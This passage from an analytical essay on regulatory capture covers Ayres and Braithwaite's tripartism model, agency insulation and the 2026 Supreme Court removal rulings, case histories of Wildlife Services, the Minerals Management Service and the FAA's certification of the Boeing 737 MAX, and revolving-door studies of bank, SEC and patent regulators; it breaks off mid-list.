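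| Year | Permits and advice | Surveys, research and audit | Total | Factories surveyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $90m | $10m | $100m | 400, chosen at random |
| 2 | $89m | $3m | $92m | 60 volunteers |
| 5 | $102m | $3m | $105m | 60 volunteers |

As client politics would predict, the paint firms defend the permit clerks and nobody defends the survey, so the managers cut the survey.

In the third year, reformers ask for $15 million to replace badly placed sensors. The budget committee asks how many workers breathe too much solvent. The agency has readings from 60 factories that volunteered, most of them well run, and the average looks fine. The committee could reasonably refuse the request on that evidence. Recorded violations have also fallen, which managers can present as progress. When the legislature has more money to spend, it funds permit processing, where anyone can measure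 the backlog.

This can continue for decades without a conspiracy, because each person involved has a defensible reason. The budget would look the same if the paint firms had secretly lobbied to end the survey.

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives figures that fit part of this sequence. The US Department of Energy's spending on environmental, health and safety programmes fell from $61 million in 1981 to $39 million in 1985. After a scandal, particularly over safety in the nuclear weapons industry, the appropriation for 1989 was $90 million. Safety spending can therefore shrink until a scandal builds support for it, but the figures don't establish that anyone's clients caused the cut, because the Reagan administration was openly committed to deregulation, which could also explain it.

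Water pollution enforcement recovered faster. Congress's audit office found that the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had dropped by 1982 to 27 percent of their 1977 peak. By 1984, after a public backlash, they were 30 percent above that peak. The auditors could count these actions because the agency had recorded them, but they would have had no records from a survey that the agency never carried out.

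### Tripartism

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a firm and an inspector who deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate and find cheaper ways to reduce harm, but that their familiarity also makes favours and bribes safer. Agencies often respond by rotating inspectors, which also disrupts useful cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed tripartism, which adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group would receive all the information available to the regulator, take part in negotiations between the firm and the agency, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. They intended this for enforcing existing laws, and thought that writing new rules would need wider participation.

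They started from the work of the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled enforcement as a game. A firm can try to achieve the purpose of a pollution rule or try to evade the rule. The agency can be flexible or demand everything in the rulebook, including a scrubber that the firm's new process has made unnecessary.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm cooperates** | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2m | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4m |
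| **Firm evades** | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1m | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3m |

In a single year, evasion is cheaper for the firm whatever the agency does, and strictness removes more pollution whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, which removes 75 tons and costs the firm $3 million. Both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million. They can reach that outcome if they deal with each other every year and the agency is flexible after a year of cooperation and strict after a year of evasion. A firm that starts evading and never stops then saves $1 million in the first year and loses $1 million in every later year. It does better to cooperate if it values a dollar next year at more than 50 cents today.

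The threat fails if the agency won't carry it out. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a captured agency as one that gives weight α to the firm's payoff and weight 1 − α to the public's:

agency's payoff = α × (firm's payoff) + (1 − α) × (public's payoff)

Suppose removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public. When a firm evades, flexibility is worth $(2 − 3α) million to the agency and strictness is worth $(3 − 6α) million. The agency therefore stops punishing evasion once α exceeds one third. A firm that had been cooperating then saves $1 million a year, and the public loses $2 million.

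Some concern for the firm's costs is useful, though, because an agency with none will demand the needless scrubber. If that demand had led to permanent conflict, a more sympathetic agency could move both sides to the better outcome of 100 tons and $2 million. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", although it isn't capture in the usual sense, because the public gains. With these numbers, the agency gives up the scrubber only when α passes the same one-third mark, so an agency sympathetic enough to be reasonable is also too sympathetic to punish, and the firm will take advantage by evading. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that training and professional disapproval could teach officials to be reasonable and still be willing to punish.

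A public-interest group restores the threat of enforcement because it can sue when the agency won't. The firm then has to win over the agency and every group with the right to sue, while its gain from evasion stays the same. If winning over each one costs $300,000 a year and evasion saves the firm $1 million a year, the firm profits when it has to win over only the agency. With three groups added, the cost rises to $1.2 million, so the firm does better to cooperate.

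But a firm can also capture a group that watches the agency, and a second group added to watch the first could be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite answered that the watching role must be open to challengers. They took the idea from economists who argued that a firm with no current competitors may still keep its prices low if others could easily enter the market. In their simplest version, one group at a time holds the seat. Rival groups compete for it, and rival candidates within the group compete to represent it. Members of all the groups can see what the representative agreed to, so rivals have a reason to replace a representative who gives in to the firm. The firm would then have to pay off everyone who might take his place, including people who haven't yet joined a group.

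Tripartism depends heavily on who chooses the public interest group. Ayres and Braithwaite let the state or a council of groups choose, and a captured agency could keep choosing a friendly group. Challengers also need money and expertise before they pose a threat. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that tripartism won't work where the weaker side has no power base or information, and they suggest public funding for technical advice.

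A group may also be too aggressive. Scholz studied workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that this counts against tripartism. Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints per worker, and poor enforcement could cause complaints. The right to complain is also much weaker than a seat at the negotiating table. They argue that exclusion makes groups more aggressive, because a group without information can't tell a cooperating firm from a cheating one and does better to demand strict treatment of both. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, however, presents a choice between internal overseers who are biased against the public and external ones who make officials worry too much about investigations.

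The simplest application is in workplace safety. A union representative would accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting, receive the report and be able to take the same enforcement action as the inspector. Ayres and Braithwaite report that most Australian states had recently adopted reforms along these lines. The rest of their case is largely theoretical. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtle and varied the influence of interest groups is, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

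Tripartism would help with the hidden harms that alarms miss, but only if the regulator knows about them. In year five, a group with full access to the paint agency's files would find only readings from 60 volunteers. To learn more, the group would need the right to take its own measurements, or the agency would need money for a proper survey.

### Insulating the agency

Other reformers try to limit the pressure that politicians and industries can put on an agency. In a 2010 article, *Insulating Agencies*, the law professor Rachel Barkow argued that lawyers had focused too much on whether the president can remove an agency's head at will. Other features may matter as much for preventing capture, including the agency's source of funding, the background of its staff, conflicts among its duties, and its ability to publish information that politicians find hard to ignore.

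| Design choice | What it can prevent | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding from fees or a fixed levy | Legislators punishing strict enforcement through the annual budget | The agency may come to depend on the firms that pay |
| Fixed terms, party balance and limits on industry background | One president or one industry filling every seat | Fewer candidates know the industry well |
| Removal only for good cause | Politicians dismissing an official who offends their supporters | It also protects a captured official |
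| Separate agencies for promotion and safety | Managers trading safety for growth | The safety agency may have few political friends |
| A duty to publish data | Officials hiding bad results | There is nothing to publish if nobody measures |

None of these choices alone would have saved the paint survey. Managers with a secure total budget could still move money from surveys to permits, and the agency could meet a duty to publish with figures from the 60 volunteers. The legislature would have to reserve money for measurement and specify which data the agency must collect and publish. That would leave managers less free to respond to a more urgent danger.

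The main drawback of insulation is weaker democratic control. Voters who elect a president to reform a captured agency may find that its leaders have years left in office. The case of William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also suggests that insulation does not always prevent capture. According to Justice Neil Gorsuch, Humphrey perhaps owed his appointment partly to close connections with lumber interests that had suffered from an FTC investigation. President Franklin Roosevelt fired him because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal, but in 1935 the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid the removal of FTC members without cause.

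### The removal rulings of 2026

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overturned that precedent. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025 because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. The majority reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues firms, and that the Constitution gives this power to the president. It also argued that independent agencies are insulated "from the President" but "not from politics", since they tend to become more dependent on Congress.

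The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the president can now likely remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception, at least for now. The Research Service reads *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, as upholding protection for the central bank's governors because of its distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, says the Court ruled more narrowly that the administration had failed to let Governor Lisa Cook argue her case. The three dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule.

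For most commissions, then, Congress has probably lost the third option in the table, and party balance has become a weaker protection. A commissioner from the minority party can read the agency's files and object in public, but a president with the power to fire her can silence her. The ruling does not directly affect funding, separate missions or a duty to publish, although a president can now put more pressure on the people responsible for them.

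The Research Service suggests Congress could require a minimum number of members, or votes from more than a bare majority, before a commission acts. It warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act. This is a serious weakness where the industry wants no enforcement. A president could fire enough commissioners to leave the agency short of its minimum, and inspections or fines that needed the commission's approval would stop. Congress could also take powers back from the commissions, but Gorsuch expects a president would veto such a law, so its supporters would need two thirds of both houses.

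The Court left open how far its reasoning extends to bodies that only investigate and inform. It cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. Congress might therefore still be able to protect the head of a body that inspects agencies and publishes what it finds, if the body can't make rules or bring lawsuits. Such a body could carry out the patrols that legislators tend to neglect, but it would rely on others to act on its reports.

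## Case histories of three US agencies accused of serving their industries

Official inquiries have examined three US agencies that critics accuse of serving the industries they deal with. Wildlife Services kills animals for ranchers and other clients, the Minerals Management Service leased and regulated offshore oil fields until 2010, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Regulatory capture might explain what the inquiries found, but so might a bad mandate, too few staff or deception by a company, and each would require a different remedy.

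### Wildlife Services

Wildlife Services, part of APHIS in the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), works for almost anyone who asks. Its staff shoot coyotes for sheep ranchers, but they also chase birds off runways and test wild animals for disease. Its "cooperators", according to APHIS, include federal and state agencies, counties, businesses and livestock groups. Congress pays about half the bill, and cooperators pay the rest. APHIS (2024) gives comparable figures for two years earlier.

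| | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money from Congress | $166.5m | $138.3m |
| Money from cooperators | $119.9m | $124.5m |
| Share of spending that protects agriculture | 27.65% | 32.99% |

Funding from Congress fell by $28 million, but if the shares apply to the whole budget, spending on agriculture rose from about $79 million to $87 million. That would fit the client-politics prediction that farmers keep their services in a lean year. However, two years are too few to establish a pattern, and "agriculture" here includes crops, fish farms and timber.

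Knudson's *There's a reason you've never heard of this wildlife-killing agency* recounts that a scientific panel told the interior secretary in 1964 that predator control went well beyond what the public interest could justify. In 1971, a second panel considered the money from livestock growers and quoted the proverb "He who pays the piper calls the tune." But individual livestock owners pay no fee when federal staff come to their land, according to Michigan Public's *'That's a bloodbath'* (2024), which carries an NPR investigation. Ranchers' influence therefore probably depends more on Congress than on what they pay the agency.

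The American Sheep Industry Association (2025) asked Congress for $25.5 million for the agency's research into methods of preventing damage. This counts against the idea that clients defend an agency's services but let its research be cut. However, ranchers can use better methods, while they might lose the service if a study found that killing coyotes isn't worth the cost.

Outsiders have struggled to observe the agency's work. In 2012, while reporting for the Sacramento Bee, Knudson asked to watch predator control on public land in Nevada, and the agency refused. He could learn where and how animals had died only through Freedom of Information Act requests. The Los Angeles Times article *Congressmen question costs, mission of Wildlife Services agency* (2014) reports that Peter DeFazio, a Democratic congressman from Oregon, had spent years asking for information, including the names of clients.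 The agency says it withholds the names to protect farmers' privacy. It also has less choice than its critics imply, since in 2004 a court injunction was already limiting what it could release about cooperators.

The agency has published annual totals for 30 years. In fiscal year 2025 its staff encountered 28.1 million animals and drove off nearly 90 percent of them unharmed. They killed about 2.83 million, 87 percent of which were invasive species rather than native wildlife. But the totals combine all species, so a starling chased off a runway counts the same as a wolf. In *OIG Audit Emphasizes Need for Wildlife Services Reform*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, puts the share killed at 98 percent for large carnivores.

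The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service Wildlife Services Aircraft Acquisition* (2004) describes the best-documented favour to an industry, in which Wildlife Services helped a Wyoming industry group buy a Piper Super Cub fitted out for hunting predators. Wildlife Services paid more than $25,000 for modifications that a repair company had already made, and supplied an engine worth about $20,000, without a binding agreement with the company or the group. The group paid $34,500, 43 percent of the total, and became the plane's owner. A budget analyst split one bill of about $10,000 into five because it exceeded the limit on staff purchase cards. APHIS, the parent agency of Wildlife Services, replied that it had safety concerns about the plane it had been leasing before, and that it still owned the engine.

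The inspector general learned of this because the owner of the earlier plane lost his contract and complained to a senator. Fire-alarm oversight worked for a businessman who knew what he had lost, much as McCubbins and Schwartz said it should, but someone who only objected to shooting coyotes from the air would never have seen the invoices.

*The killing agency* (Knudson, 2012) relies on former employees. It begins with Gary Strader, a trapper who found a golden eagle, a federally protected bird, dead in one of his snares in Nevada. Strader says his supervisor told him to bury it if nobody had seen it. He also told the Los Angeles Times that the agency fired him for reporting that colleagues had killed five mountain lions from aircraft, which is a felony. A dismissed employee isn't an ideal witness, but a former agent in Wyoming separately described orders to leave dead pets out of the reports.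 If both men are right, the published totals are too low, and obtaining more of the same records would not reveal the unreported deaths.

Another article in the series covered a Nevada project that spent $500,000 over eight years killing nearly 1,000 coyotes and 45 mountain lions to increase mule deer numbers. NRDC's *Sacramento Bee details the environmental consequences of federal predator control* quotes a biologist who tracked the project and concluded it had made no difference.

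DeFazio and a Republican colleague, John Campbell, asked for a complete audit. In 2013 an internal review found that the agency's accounts could not be reconciled and that $12 million in a special account was missing. DeFazio had been asking the agency for financial information, but he learned of the review from the Los Angeles Times. A spokeswoman said the agency had begun making the changes the review recommended.

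The inspector general's staff then got the access that Knudson did not get. They visited five states and 12 district sites, went into the field with 40 specialists and watched hunting from aircraft, according to APHIS (2015). The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2015) lists inaccurate entries in the agency's database and work agreements that its staff had failed to renew every five years. It reports no problems with the killing itself, which complied with federal and state law. The office later checked what the agency had done about the audit's seven recommendations (USDA Office of Inspector General, 2018).

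NRDC objected that the auditors had set out to determine whether the killing was "justified and effective" but made no findings on that point. It also complained that they had sampled the states with the fewest accidental kills. Both objections are serious. In addition, specialists accompanied by an auditor knew they were being watched and may have behaved differently. The agency's statute is also so broad that complying with it is weak evidence of public benefit. APHIS nevertheless announced that the audit had found the programme "necessary and important".

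The same office has since examined how the agency investigates livestock deaths in the range of the endangered Mexican wolf. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Wildlife Services' Role in Administering the Mexican Wolf Recovery Program* recommends training the investigators and setting a clear policy on the photographs that must support each report.

NPR did some of the work that the 2015 auditors had left out. Its reporters obtained thousands of Montana work orders from June 2019 to June 2022 and found that staff had killed about 11,000 wild animals on properties where the agency had recorded a threat from wildlife but no livestock killed or injured. At one location staff killed 318 coyotes. Killing predators before they attack may save some lambs, and ranchers may not report every loss. But the records are hard to reconcile with the agency's claim that, apart from invasive species,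 it kills only animals that attack livestock or cause damage.

NPR also calculated that staff had killed 6 percent of Montana's wolves over harm to 0.002 percent of its livestock. The percentages differ mostly because Montana has over 2,000 times as many cattle and sheep as wolves. The counts are more informative. At five locations staff killed 71 wolves, and wolves harmed 61 cattle and sheep.

Courts and other government bodies have restrained the agency more than the audit did. Judges in Idaho and California required it to show that its methods worked before it continued killing coyotes and cougars there. In 2023 or 2024 (accounts differ), the Bureau of Land Management banned the M-44, a baited device that sprays cyanide into an animal's mouth, from the land it manages. Reported M-44 kills fell from 4,664 in 2024 to 202 in 2025, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *"Cyanide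 Bombs" Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026). In 2025 the agency still killed about as many native animals as in each of the previous three years. Outsiders also learned of some deaths from a state government report, according to KLCC's *Federal agency accidentally killed 2 protected Oregon wolves last year* (2026).

In 2026 the federal government began to reverse these restraints. A memorandum signed in April dropped the cyanide ban, and the public found out three weeks later when a news outlet obtained it, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Endangers Wild Animals by Authorising Lethal Cyanide Bombs* (2026). In a report, a House committee told the agency to integrate M-44s fully into its work, as the Humane World Action Fund (2026) noted with alarm. Rep. Huffman's office complained in *Rep. Huffman Fights Back to Protect Families, Pets from Cyanide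 Bombs* that the House majority refused to allow a vote on restoring the ban. In October the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, urged states to review their protections for wolves, according to KUNC's *Presidential executive order asks states to weigh in on future of wolves* (2026).

Congress gave non-lethal work less than 2 percent of the agency's wildlife management budget in the five years before NPR's investigation. But the American Sheep Industry Association (2026) credits the agency with helping more than 7,300 producers use guard animals, fencing and similar methods in fiscal year 2025.

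Client politics written into law explains most of this record. Because the statute authorises the killing, critics have trouble meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. They could argue that the public interest changed when Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973 and that the agency failed to adapt. But the recent orders came openly from elected politicians and their appointees, so if ranchers have captured anyone, it is more likely Congress than the agency. The Wyoming plane deal is better evidence against the agency, though only a single example, because staff broke purchasing rules to help an industry group.

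### The Minerals Management Service

In 1982 Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS), after a commission found that the government was failing to collect royalties oil companies owed. He also made it responsible for leasing the seabed and for safety on offshore rigs. Congress set its budget, part of which came from rents companies paid on their leases. In fiscal year 2008 the agency brought in more than $23 billion, which made it one of the government's largest sources of income apart from taxes. A safety rule that slowed drilling would therefore have delayed revenue.

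Hardly anyone outside the industry could see what happened on a rig far out at sea. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, according to a safety board that the Interior Department set up in 2010.

The Interior Department's inspector general, Earl Devaney, could question staff at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) and read their records. In September 2008 he published three reports on the revenue side of MMS. One dealt with a Colorado office that ran a programme to collect royalties as oil and gas and then sell them. About a third of the office's staff had taken gifts from oil companies, and some had used illegal drugs or had sexual relationships with people in the industry. Devaney called it "a culture of ethical failure", and the department decided in 2009 to end the programme.

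These reports became the best-known evidence that the oil industry had captured MMS, but the people they described sold oil and had no part in rig safety. A less famous but more relevant report, released in May 2010, found that inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted hunting and fishing trips and sports tickets from companies, mostly before 2007. One inspector checked a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it.

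The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The crew had misread a test of whether the cement was keeping oil and gas out of the well. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), neither required that test nor had rules for interpreting it. The national commission that President Obama appointed blamed management failures at BP and its contractors. It also criticised MMS, which it said lacked the money and expertise to supervise drilling in deep water.

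The commission's history of one safety rule is stronger evidence of capture than the gifts are. In 1991 MMS proposed requiring each offshore company to run a formal system for managing safety. The industry openly opposed a requirement and wrote its own voluntary standard. MMS went along with this, and was still working on a mandatory rule when the well blew out nearly twenty years later. It issued the rule about six months after the blowout.

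The public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan disputes the usual diagnosis in *Captured by Disaster?*, his chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book. He argues that MMS mostly did what elected politicians and much of the public wanted by producing more oil at home and collecting the revenue. Considerable evidence supports him. Congress reduced royalties in 1995 to encourage deepwater drilling. In 2008, when petrol passed $4 a gallon, it let a long-standing ban on drilling off much of the American coast expire. Obama proposed opening new areas to drilling three weeks before the explosion. When Congress investigated MMS in those years, it asked mainly about lost royalties, such as those from deepwater leases whose drafters had left out a clause restoring full payment when prices rose.

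Carrigan's reading better explains the agency's general enthusiasm for drilling. It is less convincing about the 1991 safety proposal, because few voters can have had a view on it. It also does not rule out capture at a higher level, since oil companies lobbied the politicians whose wishes MMS was following.

The two diagnoses also lead to different expectations of the remedy. By October 2011 the Interior Department had replaced MMS with separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. This removed the conflict between safety and income within one agency, but royalty staff and offshore inspectors had already worked in different divisions and states. The split could not change what Congress and the public wanted from the oil fields. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the new safety bureau still relied on investigation and enforcement procedures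 from before the disaster. Carrigan's later book, *Structured to Fail?*, finds that regulators with several purposes tend to perform worse, but warns that separating the purposes can make them harder to coordinate.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mandate in 1996, after a fatal airline crash. This remedy did not stop the agency from later certifying the Boeing 737 MAX.

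The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and the law lets it delegate the work. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets selected employees, paid and managed by Boeing, review and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 employees did this work, supervised by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff. These employees could examine the whole aircraft, but the FAA depended heavily on what they and their managers passed on.

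The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed it back down. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and moved the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A fault in a single sensor could activate it.

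Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents that described the change to MCAS, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the agency's certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they did not. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and did not require simulator training. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training.

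Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Between the two crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had told pilots how to respond, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A House committee made the estimate public a year later.

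The inquiries disagreed about delegation. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and reported signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39 percent of respondents reported perceiving such pressure. The committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was sound. Both conclusions can be true, since the FAA could have followed its procedures and still not learned what it needed to know.

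Deception explains the missing information about MCAS better than capture, because a firm has little reason to deceive officials who would have approved its plane anyway. In 2021, Boeing settled with prosecutors for more than $2.5 billion and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. Capture is a better fit for the wider system of delegation. Aviation companies had long lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in a law that President Trump signed in October 2018, just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash. The managers who overruled their specialists may also have been captured, although an agency has to settle technical disputes somehow, and its specialists are sometimes wrong.

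In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve the employees a company chooses for delegated work, banned interference with them, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to give others access for a repair, and that someone had put it back without the four bolts needed to hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal, so an inspector who read the aircraft's paperwork would have found nothing wrong. In its 2025 final report, the board blamed Boeing's training and supervision and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor.

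This was a failure of factory inspection, unlike the MCAS failure, which concerned design approval. The FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, admitted in 2024 that the agency had been "too hands off" and had focused on auditing paperwork. The agency capped production of the MAX at 38 planes a month and sent more inspectors to the factories. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA's methods for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were still ineffective.

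The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing and has restored some of the powers it withdrew. It renewed Boeing's authorization for three years from June 2025. That September it proposed fines of about $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated powers to approve a plane that the colleague had found did not meet the standards. The same month, it again began letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes, a power it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA issue the certificates in alternate weeks. If the FAA published the defects found later in each group of planes, outsiders could roughly compare the two sets of inspectors, unless Boeing held back its most doubtful planes for its own weeks.

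### How cases come to light

The MMS and FAA cases are well documented because people died. After a disaster, investigators get subpoena power, staff and public attention, and they look for lax regulation. A full review of its files would embarrass almost any agency, including some whose only problem is a shortage of inspectors. Nobody has looked as closely at agencies with similar weaknesses whose industries avoided disaster by luck.

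This can distort estimates in either direction. Suppose 10 of 100 agencies are captured, and disasters lead to inquiries at 4 of those and at 9 of the other 90. Investigators who diagnose every case correctly will find capture at 4 of 13 agencies, or 31 percent, which is about three times the true rate. If the captured agencies instead hide all their failures, investigators will study only the 9 uncaptured agencies and find no capture.

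A lost contract, former employees and persistent reporters drew attention to Wildlife Services without a disaster, but people still had to suspect something before they looked. The cases can show how an industry gets a plane, delays a safety rule or keeps a regulator ignorant. To estimate how often this happens, researchers need to study agencies or inspectors chosen regardless of whether anything went wrong.

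## Statistics and records on inspectors who are close to the industry

Banks and patent applicants leave records with their regulators whether or not anything goes wrong, so researchers who use these records avoid the bias that comes from studying only scandals. They mainly want to know whether officials are more lenient with firms they are close to. An official may hope to work for an industry, live in a state that depends on it, or work in one of its buildings.

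### The same bank under two supervisors

Strict and lenient inspectors are hard to compare when firms can choose who inspects them. An American bank can get its charter from a state or the federal government, and a bank that expects trouble may choose the more lenient supervisor. A 1994 law gave economists a way around this problem. It let state and federal examiners take turns examining state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size, to spare the banks two examinations in the same year. Whose turn it is depends on the date, regardless of the bank's condition.

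In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The ratings run from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one that causes extreme concern. Federal examiners gave worse ratings, by about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's own ratings over time. They also made most of the downgrades.

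| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the rating for a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. Some banks began adjusting their accounts two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so the ratings probably understate how much the examiners differed.

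Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' lending grew no more slowly under federal examiners, which is evidence against the idea that those examiners were too harsh. They also found that leniency by state examiners was associated with worse outcomes. A bank was 40 percent more likely to fall into severe distress later when the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider. This doesn't prove that leniency caused the distress, because lenient examiners weren't assigned to states at random. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the same rotation to study strictness in the 2008 financial crisis, on the reasoning that banks flagged early by examiners were likely to get more scrutiny until the crisis ended.

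State examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak. If a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap in leniency between its examiners and federal ones was about 50 percent wider. Examiners may have wanted to protect local jobs and lending, which would be a form of closeness to the industry that arose without any effort by bankers. States that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners were less lenient.

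The evidence did not support corruption as an explanation, because leniency was unrelated to how often a state's officials were convicted of corrupt practices. In the 2012 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues had written that capture could explain some of the differences between states. State examiners were especially lenient towards large banks. They may have been influenced by the fees state agencies charge, which rise with a bank's assets, but large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, which could also explain the leniency.

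Agarwal and colleagues also used CVs from a networking website to estimate how many examiners in each state later moved into finance. The most lenient states had the fewest examiners move to banks, the opposite of what would be expected if examiners were being lenient to get jobs there.

### Working for the next employer

Officials who want a job in industry can do favours for a future employer, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, or they can be tough, because a firm that defends clients against the government will pay well for someone who knows how the government wins. An official's best choice depends on whether the employer wants her skill or her influence over former colleagues.

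Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested these predictions on about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for a bank regulator. More regulators left for private jobs in periods when their agency was imposing many severe penalties, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency. More people also joined the agencies in those periods. Lucca and colleagues suggest that officials learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. This would give officials a reason to favour needlessly complicated rules, so the public could lose even if nobody was lenient. The test is crude, as Lucca and colleagues acknowledge. A wave of penalties makes banks want advice from former regulators, and the people they hire may not be the ones who imposed the penalties.

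Data on individual lawyers address the question more directly. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007, and 31 percent of them left for private law firms. The study's measures of toughness were the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

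SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but did not differ in how often their cases led to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. A move from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile of such specialisation was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. There were also some signs of favours. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

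Talent could explain part of this, since good lawyers win cases and also get hired. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, and argued that talent alone should have produced tougher results among everyone who left, whatever firm they joined. But firms that regularly face the SEC in court are best placed to notice which SEC lawyers are good, so they may hire the more talented ones.

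Another limitation is that deHaan and colleagues could study only cases in which the SEC had filed civil charges. If a lawyer investigated ten companies, quietly dropped the four that the firm she hoped to join represented, and won large damages from the other six, she would look tough on their measures. They looked for indirect signs of this by examining cases with heavy media coverage, which would be hard to drop, and found no difference in outcomes.

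Patent examiners leave a fuller record because the US patent office keeps data on failed as well as successful applications. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent covers. Most applicants act through law firms, and many examiners later work for those firms at higher pay. Each specialised unit distributes applications among its examiners more or less at random, so an examiner can't easily help a firm by choosing its best applications.

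Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, examined more than a million patent applications. In the July 2024 revision, they estimate that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The overall grant rate was 63 percent. The smallest estimate compares decisions by the same examiner and accounts for each firm's usual success rate.

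An examiner might admire a firm's work, grant its applications on merit and then choose to join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann have several answers to this:

- Examiners were also lenient towards other firms near their future employer. They granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to firms in the same ZIP code, where they might have hoped to find a job.
- The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
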